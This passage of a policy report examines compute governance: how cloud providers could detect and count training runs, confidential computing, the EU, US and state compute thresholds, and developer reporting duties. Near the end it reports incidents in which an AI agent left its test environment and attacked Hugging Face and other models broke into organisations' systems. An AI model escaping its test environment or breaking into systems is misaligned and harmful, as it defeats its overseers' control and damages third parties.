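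However, disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. If Fjordlys's run slowed by as much, it would take between 42 and 98 days instead of 30, and the bill would rise from $259 million to between $360 million and $840 million. A company that only wants to avoid paperwork would be unlikely to pay that much, though a state-backed customer trying to avoid an export ban might.

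Neither experiment answers the question for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a developer scores a model's attempts at tasks. Producing those attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering a paying customer. If they take up most of the run, the chips will spend most of their time doing the same physical work as inference. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their training runs, and none of Gargiulo and Kulp's three training set-ups used it, so their accuracy figures can't be applied to it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more broadly that training and inference may become harder to separate as their computations converge, but this is a forecast and would need testing.

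Even a perfect training detector would miss much of what now matters under the law. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), the BIS rule exempts some commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed, but not if they include generative models. Jones Day adds that the rule covers remote access used to train models for companies from the restricted countries. Power readings don't show who will receive the finished model, though they might help to identify its type. Rahman and Tajdari describe another system that distinguished families of inference work with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but its measuring tool added at least 1,200 per cent to the running time, which no commercial customer would accept during normal work. The provider mostly has to ask the customer about the model's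 type and recipient, or see the customer's code and data.

### Adding up the computation

Counting a customer's operations, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting, is easier than identifying what the customer is running. From the bill, a provider can calculate the most operations a customer could have performed. Fjordlys's 120,000 GPUs, running at top speed for the 30 days of April, could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so no run on those machines that month can exceed that total. The same calculation rules out nearly all the provider's other customers, because they haven't rented enough chips to reach any frontier threshold.

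The ceiling assumes the chips ran at top speed throughout, so the provider can get a more accurate figure from counters inside the chips that record how busy each chip was. If Fjordlys's chips averaged 40 per cent of top speed, the counter readings would match the earlier estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁶. If the provider can't read the counters, it can estimate from electricity use, but it would first have to calibrate the estimate for each type of chip, because power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

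Even the measured total is an upper limit for any single model. Fjordlys might have spent half of April on experiments, on a failed run that it restarted, or on serving a chatbot. The final model would then have taken about 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold in order 14110. The provider can divide the total further by checking which machines exchanged data, because machines that never communicate can't be training the same model. It can't tell from the traffic whether Fjordlys started with a blank model or continued training one that had already used a lot of computation elsewhere. If a law counts all the computation behind a model, that difference could change whether the model exceeds the threshold, and the provider could establish it only from the customer's files or the customer's own statement.

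Heim and colleagues recommend recording a customer's computing speed as well as the total computation used. A customer that computes fast enough to pass a threshold within three months, but leaves after one, will have a modest total. From the speed, the provider could tell that the customer had the capacity for a much larger run, and that it might be worth asking whether the work continued elsewhere.

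*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that future chips carry purpose-built meters to track clock cycles or similar signs of activity. It argues that hardware-backed reports would be more trustworthy because a regulator could be more confident that they came from the chips in question. The meters would add fairly little for an ordinary cloud rental, because the provider owns the chips and has no obvious reason to miscount. They would matter more when the developer and the provider are the same company.

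### Runs spread across providers and sites

A provider that runs several data centres can combine its own records fairly easily. If a customer splits a training run between two providers, each may see only a moderately large job, and they can't combine their records unless they exchange information. Developers such as Anthropic routinely rent from several companies, so a provider can't treat a customer's use of another supplier as suspicious. It would need to know whether the customer's jobs at both companies belong to the same run.

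Heim and colleagues expected the economics to discourage deliberate splitting. In their view, each new generation of models needs about ten times the computation of the last. If a government set its threshold just above the current models, a customer would need more than ten providers to keep every part of a next-generation run below it, and there may not be ten with enough chips. The argument is persuasive for that threshold, but far fewer providers would be enough if the government set a higher one, or if developers found ways to make better models with only two or three times the computation.

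*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that regulators could detect even training runs divided between providers. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each measures its customers' work and knows who they are, and that all send reports on large jobs to each other or to a central body. The reports could use code numbers in place of company names. They also assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They would consider the scheme successful if it forced a secretive developer to take three years or more, because other developers would have advanced further by then.

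Seferis and Fist argue that detection is feasible, but they have no experiment to support this. Their conclusion depends heavily on the shared reports, which they describe as only partly in place, and they expect the main difficulty to be getting governments to agree. A developer that rents in America, Europe and the Gulf would be visible to the scheme only if all three took part. The scheme also depends on each provider recognising training on its own machines, so the untested cases, such as reinforcement learning and very large clusters, are weak points here too.

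Advances in training methods may make the problem harder. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer before exchanging data, so training depends less on the fast links within a single large site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that these methods make it much more practical to divide a run between providers, but that how likely anyone is to try is uncertain. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers whether developers could train at frontier scale without any large data centre. The experiments were still small when Seferis and Fist reviewed the evidence for such methods; those they cite used four servers with eight GPUs each.

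### What confidential computing could prove

Without seeing a customer's code and data, a provider can't confirm that the customer ran a required safety test or left certain data out of training, however good the provider's measurements are. Confidential computing might let the customer prove such things without revealing the code or data. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that keeps its contents encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them.

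*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's version of confidential computing works. The customer's software runs in encrypted memory, and the provider never holds the keys. The hardware also encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs in the same system. When the software starts, the hardware produces a signed measurement, or fingerprint, of it. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's and confirm which program is running, a process called attestation. The GPU releases its keys only after attestation succeeds.

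Suppose a regulator and Fjordlys agree on a training program that also records which datasets it reads and how many operations it performs. Fjordlys runs the program in the protected environment and sends the regulator the signed fingerprint and the record. The regulator can then confirm that the agreed program produced the record, without receiving the data or the finished model. The regulator still has to trust Nvidia's hardware, and someone has to examine the program beforehand, because attestation shows which software ran, not whether it counts correctly.

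Companies can already buy confidential computing for AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls Nvidia's platform the most mature one aimed at AI, says that organisations can use it for training in the cloud, and mentions products from Microsoft and Google. Using confidential computing to prove facts about a training run to a regulator is much less developed. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these proofs in commercial use, and that researchers had done less work on training than on audits of finished models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) still described the existing uses of confidential computing as "likely limited", and gave the example of a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. An evaluation only runs a finished model,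 which takes far less computing than training one.

Scale is the main obstacle. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) calls it "often impractical" to train a large model entirely inside a protected environment, referring to protected areas on main processors, which are more widely available than the GPU versions but far slower at this work. The paper proposes that ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculation while the protected processor repeats a random sample of it and records whether the results match. This method is meant to prove only that the training limited how much the model could reveal about any individual in the data. Nvidia's GPU protection avoids the slow processor, but the arrangement described for its Blackwell chips covers only the GPUs in one system. A frontier run connects thousands of such systems, and the traffic between them would also need protection.

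Confidential computing also limits what the state can obtain, because a provider without the keys can't hand over the contents of the machines, even when a court orders it to. A government that encouraged the technique would rely on customers to supply the proofs it wanted.

A proof about one run also does not cover other runs that the customer did not disclose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses hardware designed to prove that certain operations did not take place, but describes the wider design as at an early stage. For now, the regulator would have to rely on the provider's own records to detect undisclosed runs. If Fjordlys proved that it had trained a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, and the counters showed that its chips had performed 1.2 × 10²⁶ in the same month, the regulator could ask what the rest had been for.

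## How much computing should trigger a duty

A cloud provider can learn from the counters in its chips that Fjordlys performed about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in April. Whether it has to report this depends on the legal threshold. Legislators have so far chosen round powers of ten, and the main American threshold is ten times the European one.

### Calculating the total

*Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) gives a formula for the amount of computing, which a cloud provider can also apply to its own records: number of chips × seconds × top speed of one chip × share of that speed reached.

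A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (roughly that of Nvidia's H100), would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations if the chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed. Together they would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the run would last 2.5 million seconds.

The customer uses 69.4 million chip-hours in that time. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median price of a reserved H100 at $3.26 an hour in early November 2026, which makes the rent about $226 million. Amazon's list price for prepaid blocks of the same chip is $5.97 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which would make the rent $415 million. A customer this large would negotiate, and Sarı's index leaves out negotiated contracts, so the real price could be well below either figure.

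A developer can also estimate the number of operations used in training from the model's design. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model uses every parameter to process every token, the total is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, because each parameter requires about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 10²⁶ operations.

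The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that estimates 0.8 × 10²⁵ in good faith could therefore actually use slightly more than 10²⁵. A cloud provider would normally have to use the first method, since it doesn't know how many parameters or tokens its customer is using.

The Commission also counts every operation equally, no matter how precise the numbers are. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer that switches to them may reach a threshold in fewer days on the same machines.

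### What belongs in the count

Under the EU's AI Act, the computing total includes the first training run, later fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour), and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another model). If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100. It also counts the computation used to produce any existing parameters that the developer builds into the new model. It does not count safety tests, failed experiments, or the training of separate models used to score the main model's answers.

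The most important exclusion concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model. Suppose Fjordlys trains a parent with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and then distils it into a small model with 0.5 × 10²⁵. The Commission would count the operations used to generate private training data with the parent, but not those used to train the parent. If generating the data took less than another 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the small model would stay under the European threshold, even though much of its ability came from a model far above it.

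American definitions are shorter. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (a version printed before final passage) counts computing used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data or distillation. Opponents of the bill told WTTW News, in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, that smaller companies adapting someone else's large model would typically fall within the definition. That depends on whether a company that fine-tunes a model "trains" it, which the definition doesn't settle.

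### The numbers in law and the reasons for them

Three figures recur. The table applies the worked example to each of them.

| Operations | Time on the example cluster | Rent at $3.26 per chip-hour | Use in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 42 minutes | $226,000 | Order 14110, for models trained mainly on biological sequences; EU, for recognising a general-purpose model |
| 10²⁵ | 2.9 days | $23 million | EU, for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
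| 10²⁶ | 29 days | $226 million | Order 14110, for other models; California, New York and Illinois |

The November 2026 BIS rule instead uses the combined speed of the rented chips, with a limit of 12 million in total processing performance.

President Biden's order 14110 introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 without explaining it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the leading model at the time. The threshold was nearly five times that, apparently so that it would cover the next generation of models but not existing ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies the first model above it as Grok-3, released in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order the month before, so by Epoch's estimates no publicly known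 model crossed the threshold while the order was in force.

The states kept the order's computing threshold. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold matches the order's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the California and New York laws also apply to frontier models. Illinois's law and New York's amended law take effect on 1 January 2027. Supporters of California's bill, quoted in an analysis for the California Legislature, said it would apply only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, which fits the $226 million in the example.

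The European threshold is closer to the amount of compute developers had already used. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which reproduces part of the AI Act's preamble, says that systemic risks come from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. The threshold of 10²⁵ was about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, so it covered the leading model of the day. The preamble doesn't explain why the figure is 10²⁵ rather than, say, 3 × 10²⁵, but describes it as an initial one that should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

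The Commission explained the EU's 10²³ figure in more detail. It wanted to identify general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, so it based the figure on the computation typically used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Its estimates for eight models of roughly that size ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. The figure is only indicative. A weather model or chess program trained with 10²⁴ operations would not count as general-purpose, because it can't do anything else.

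Order 14110 set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data than for other models. This is probably because models of DNA or proteins take far less computation to train than leading language models, but a good one might still help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The state laws have no equivalent threshold. They cover "foundation models", which are trained on broad data for general use, so a specialised biology model would probably fall outside them whatever its size.

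The European threshold is also easier to change than California's. The European Commission can amend it without a new act of Parliament, and must do so when technology makes it necessary. The threshold was still 10²⁵ as of 27 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Article 51*. An early version of California's bill let the attorney general adjust who was covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the state's technology department, starting by January 2027. California's threshold therefore stays at 10²⁶ until the legislature passes another law.

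### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the main case for using thresholds as an initial filter. Under this approach, the amount of compute used to train a model determines whether it deserves a closer look, and officials then use other evidence to decide what, if anything, to do about it.

A filter has to work early, before anyone can test the model's capabilities, and computation is one of the few things a developer knows about a model in advance. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before a large run begins, because they have to reserve the computers anyway. California's definition of a frontier developer likewise includes a company that has started a run and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations.

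Outsiders can also check how much computing a training run uses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make computing attractive to policymakers: detectability, excludability (people can be denied access), quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. Datasets and training methods have these properties to a lesser degree. A developer can store either on a few disks, while 100,000 GPUs need a power supply and a data centre, which the developer usually rents.

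Computation and capability are linked closely enough that Epoch can estimate a model's training computation from its test scores. When a developer doesn't disclose how it trained a model, Epoch compares the model's scores with those of models whose totals are known. When it tried the method on models with known totals, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a typical 10²⁴ model from a typical 10²⁶ one, but not to tell whether a model near a threshold is above or below it. Epoch also had to restrict the comparison to models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or better, and didn't apply it to "reasoning" models, which use a lot of computation while answering. The link is therefore much weaker across generations and kinds of model.

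How accurate a threshold must be depends on what crossing it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if the duty is only to register a model, an error means that some company does more paperwork than legislators intended. A rule that prevents a company from releasing a model would need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt. This is the best answer to the complaint that computation is a crude measure, but it holds only while the duty is light. The crudeness would begin to matter if a legislature later required a licence at the same 10²⁶ threshold.

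### The case against

Hooker, a computer scientist, is the best-known critic of thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her 2024 argument that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". On this view, choosing a better number would not solve the problem, because any number would be out of date soon after legislators agreed on it.

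Better algorithms are the simplest reason a computing threshold goes out of date. If developers learn to get the same ability from a tenth of the computation, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations needs 10²⁵ a few years later and drops below the American threshold without becoming any safer. Raising the threshold to keep up with the newest models makes this worse, since older abilities, which now take less computation, fall further below it. Lowering it to keep covering dangerous abilities brings in more and more ordinary companies. A single threshold can't do both for long, so a regulator has to decide whether it wants to watch the newest models or everyone who can build a model of a given ability.

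Other techniques weaken the link for individual models. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites an analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos of four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, enlarging an existing one, and using unusually large amounts of computation when the model answers. The definitions described above cover some of these techniques, since Illinois counts fine-tuning and the Commission counts the computation behind reused parameters. Distillation remains a gap, as the example of Fjordlys's small model showed. Computation used for answers is another, and *Beyond Training* finds that none of the threshold regimes it reviews attaches a duty to inference.

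A model can use that extra computation by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or by producing many answers and choosing the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this might make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach". It also says the benefit levels off unless researchers find ways to use the additional computation, so someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says that training a model to reason at length can take very little data and computation and still improve performance significantly.

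Counting inference towards the threshold would be awkward, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. The same model might fall below the threshold when it answers a schoolchild's question and above it when it spends a week looking for software vulnerabilities. The developer also couldn't know the total in advance, so the threshold would lose its main practical advantage.

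### What recent models show

In a list that runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI names 33 models that it thinks took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and another 22 that it can't rule out. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10²⁶. Epoch puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ with high confidence and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, an estimate it labels speculative. It gives no figure for several others, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

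The list includes Inflection-2, a 2023 model whose developer reported a total of 10²⁵ operations, and Metabrain, a model from the oil company Aramco. Neither is among the leading models of 2026. A developer that trained a similar model today and slightly exceeded 10²⁵ operations would have to notify the Commission, although the AI Act lets it argue that the model lacks the capabilities the threshold is meant to indicate.

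GPT-5 shows the opposite error. Each earlier version of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that continuing this pattern would have required 10²⁷ operations for GPT-5's pre-training (the first, large stage of training). Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 instead probably used less computation than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding.

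The explanation is post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. Developers used to use about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, new reasoning techniques made post-training much more effective. Epoch's rough estimate is that a developer using them could cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old. OpenAI, with rivals gaining on it, then gave a smaller model as much post-training as time allowed.

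Epoch estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If that is right, and GPT-5 took fewer, then GPT-5 was below the American threshold of 10²⁶ when OpenAI released it in August 2025 as one of the best models in the world, and a law based on that threshold would not have covered it. But the usual margin of error in such estimates is large enough that GPT-4.5 could have been above the threshold, which would make the claim about GPT-5 much less certain. GPT-5 may well have exceeded the lower European threshold.

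This is a serious problem for a fixed threshold, but it may have been temporary. Epoch expected developers to exhaust the easy gains from post-training within about a year and return to larger runs. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5, and the reported figures for GPT-6 Astra fit that prediction. At the speeds in the worked example, 100,000 GPUs running for 90 to 120 days would perform between 3.1 × 10²⁶ and 4.1 × 10²⁶ operations. But the duration has no named source, and newer chips are faster than those in the example.

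Epoch's list stops in mid-2025, and the leading closed developers don't publish their computing totals. Epoch inferred the totals of older models from test scores, but that method doesn't work for reasoning models. Whether a new closed model has passed 10²⁶ is known mostly to the developer's own staff, and perhaps to its cloud provider's. Outsiders can't easily catch a developer that miscounts, so the case for provider reports is stronger than it was when test scores gave a usable estimate.

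It is also unclear how many models a regulator would have to deal with. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and 235 by 2030. For the European threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. In July 2026, Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* still put the number above 10²⁶ at "only a handful". Either growth has been slower than Epoch's middle projection or people outside the companies can no longer count the models accurately.

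Even 235 models could come from fewer companies, since each large developer trains several. A register with a few hundred entries would be manageable, but a regulator that meant to examine every entry in depth would need a much larger staff or a higher threshold.

### Revenue, spending and tests of capability

A threshold can measure the computation used to train a model, or the revenue or spending of the company that develops it. California and Illinois use both computation and revenue. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has some duties, and one with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, has more. California's bill originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million, but its sponsors raised it in response to opponents.

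Revenue is easy to establish from accounts, and using it as a test keeps the heavier paperwork away from small companies, but it is a poor measure of danger. If Fjordlys paid for its $259 million run with investors' money and had sales of $40 million, it would have only the lighter duties, however capable its model. The test also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose product suddenly succeeds can have up to a year before the heavier duties apply. It could also treat a large bank or oil company that trains one big model for its own use like a leading AI developer, though such a company could at least afford the lawyers. Revenue could not work as the only trigger, because it would also cover large companies that do not train AI models, such as supermarkets.

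California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the developer would have calculated that cost at the average market price of cloud computing when training started. The bill set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning a model it already covered. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says New York's law also has a condition of more than $100 million in computing costs, but Davis Wright Tremaine describes that law's threshold without mentioning a cost condition.

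A cost condition adjusts to some extent as the price of computing changes. In the worked example, if an H100 cost less than $1.44 an hour, the run would cost less than $100 million, and 10²⁶ operations would no longer be enough to trigger the duty. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the hourly price falling from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, which would have cut the rent for the same run from $460 million to $194 million. But prices don't always fall. Sarı found that the median price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 between October 2024 and November 2026, partly because the chips in the group changed. And when computing does get cheaper, a cost condition releases developers from the duty just as more people can afford a dangerous model.

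A threshold based on research and development spending would still cover a developer whose new model took less computation than its last, as happened with GPT-5. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so a threshold of $1 billion a year, for example, would have covered it in both years. That threshold would also cover companies that spend as much on self-driving cars or recommendation systems. The law could exclude them by defining which research counts, but companies would then have a reason to classify their spending as something else. The threshold would miss a small developer that distils a leading model for a few million dollars. Cloud providers couldn't apply it either, because each sees only what a customer spends on that provider's machines.

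A test of capability comes closest to measuring what legislators care about. It could cover distilled models and well-trained small ones, and exempt large mediocre ones. Under the AI Act, a model can already count as posing systemic risk because of its measured capabilities, and the Commission can designate one trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations after considering factors such as its data, its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

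Tests are difficult to use as the trigger for a duty. According to the Act's preamble, people may understand a model's full range of abilities better only after its release. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for being able to pause AI development worldwide, rejects tests as the main trigger because they don't address unknown ways a model might fail. A developer might also test half-heartedly if a good result brought new duties. The main problem is that someone has to decide which of the thousands of new models to test, and that again requires a filter that takes little effort to apply.

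The amount of computing used is probably still the best available test for when a duty to report applies, provided that the threshold is easy to change and officials can also designate models below it. Research spending would be a sensible second trigger for companies such as OpenAI, whose largest effort may no longer appear in any single training run. A cloud provider can apply only the computing threshold from its own records, so the state has to ask the developer about spending and capability.

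## Reporting by developers instead of cloud providers

A developer already knows how much computation went into a model, what the model is for and how it did in safety tests, while a cloud provider has to work these out from bills and chip counters. The European Union and three American states have put their reporting duties on whoever trains the model, wherever the computers are. Under such a rule, SpaceX has to report a model trained on its own machines at Colossus II on the same terms as Anthropic, which rents capacity there. The drawback is that the government mostly has to trust what the developer reports.

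### The 2024 survey and the plan for quarterly reports

President Biden's order 14110 treated American developers separately from the foreign customers of cloud providers, using the Defense Production Act for the American developers. This 1950 law lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence and demand reports and records from any person. It expressly allows studies of what the defence industry can produce. Unlike the emergency powers behind the cloud proposal, the act doesn't require a foreign threat, so the government could use it to question American companies.

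The order was concerned with "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously endanger security or public health, for instance by making it much easier for amateurs to build biological weapons. A company that was developing such a model, or intended to, had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from attack
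- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws

Anyone who acquired, built or held a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. A cloud provider would have had to report its own clusters under this provision, but not the customers who used them.

On 26 January 2024, three days before the department published its cloud proposal, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. The act generally forbids officials to publish the answers, so outsiders can't judge what the government learned. Later that year BIS said the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the answers must have been mainly about plans.

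In September 2024 BIS proposed turning this single survey into a quarterly requirement. Under the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a US company would have to email BIS every January, April, July and October if it was training a model above the threshold or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that had reported once and had nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing BIS.

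Suppose an American competitor made the same plans as Fjordlys, with a contract on 1 March and training throughout April. If it had decided on the run by 15 January, it would have told BIS eleven weeks before training started. If it had decided in February, its first notice would have been due on 15 April, halfway through the run. Its answers to BIS's questions would have been due in mid-May at the earliest, after the model was finished. The cloud proposal, with its 15-day deadline, would have been quicker in the second case.

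Fjordlys would have had no duty to report under the quarterly scheme, because it is not a US person. Its American cloud provider would have reported it instead. The two proposals of 2024 thus formed one system, in which American developers would report themselves and cloud providers would report foreign ones.

BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. By comparison, the department expected a cloud provider to spend 20 minutes on a report. Much of the difference comes from the red-team results and security arrangements, which a cloud provider could not have described.

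The legal argument for the scheme was more strained than the scheme. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the information was vital for ensuring that models were safe, reliable and hard to misuse. But the Defense Production Act is about industrial supply, so BIS had to present safety as a supply problem. It argued that makers of missiles, satellites and security software would build these models into their products, and that the military could not depend on models that behaved unpredictably or that an enemy could disable. That is a fair reason to ask about a model that defence contractors might use. The case for asking about a consumer chatbot depends on BIS's further argument that the defence industry must prepare for adversaries who misuse commercial models.

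BIS had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked order 14110 on 20 January 2025. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as a proposal, based on a copy made two months before the revocation. The revocation removed BIS's instruction to collect the reports. But the statute, and an older order that delegates the president's powers under it to the department, did not depend on order 14110. A president could therefore restart the reports without a new law, as long as Congress, which renews most of the statute for limited periods, has kept it in force.

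### Notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The act calls this company a "provider", which here doesn't mean a cloud provider. The company must publish a summary of the model's training data. Unless the model is open-source, the company must also keep technical documents that describe the training process, including the computation and energy used. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see the documents.

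Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of the moment when "it becomes known that it will be met". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the notice must include an estimate of the computation and how it was made, and that a developer's duties run from the start of pre-training. If Fjordlys wanted to sell its model in the EU and first knew the size of the run when it signed the contract on 1 March, its notice would be due by 15 March, a day before the cloud provider's report under the American proposal. Fjordlys would not have to wait for a reply before training.

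The developer can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, using evidence such as test results. The oil company Aramco might try this for Metabrain if it offered the model in the EU. The duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument, and if the Commission accepts it, they end when it informs the developer. If the Commission rejects it, the duties count from the day the model crossed the threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so a weak argument does not delay them.

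The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold or that the developer failed to report. If the designation was based on the model's capabilities or reach, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

The duties apply only to models placed on the EU market, so they miss some training. Offering a model through a download or a cloud service counts as placing it on the market, and so does using it internally for work essential to a product sold to others. A company that trained a model in Texas and used it only for its own research might never have to notify EU regulators. Companies that adapt someone else's model are mostly outside the rules too, because they count as a "provider" only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶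 operations, that threshold is 0.4 × 10²⁶.

Besides sending the first notice, a developer above the threshold must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list what developers send through the Commission's secure platform. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also submit a report on each model and a safety framework that sets out how they manage risk.

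### The Commission's powers and its first requests

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Article 91* of the AI Act now lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets it test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This access can include the source code.

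The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the strongest powers. The Commission may ask a developer to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article doesn't mention stopping a training run, although a request to reduce risk might affect one. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

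The Commission used its powers within weeks, after developers lost control of models during tests that summer. In July, an agent based on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. According to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent requests for information to more than thirty companies.

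Accounts of the first requests differ on their date and the number of recipients. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright. Mondaq puts the copyright group at more than thirty. Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms as recipients in an interview covered by Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

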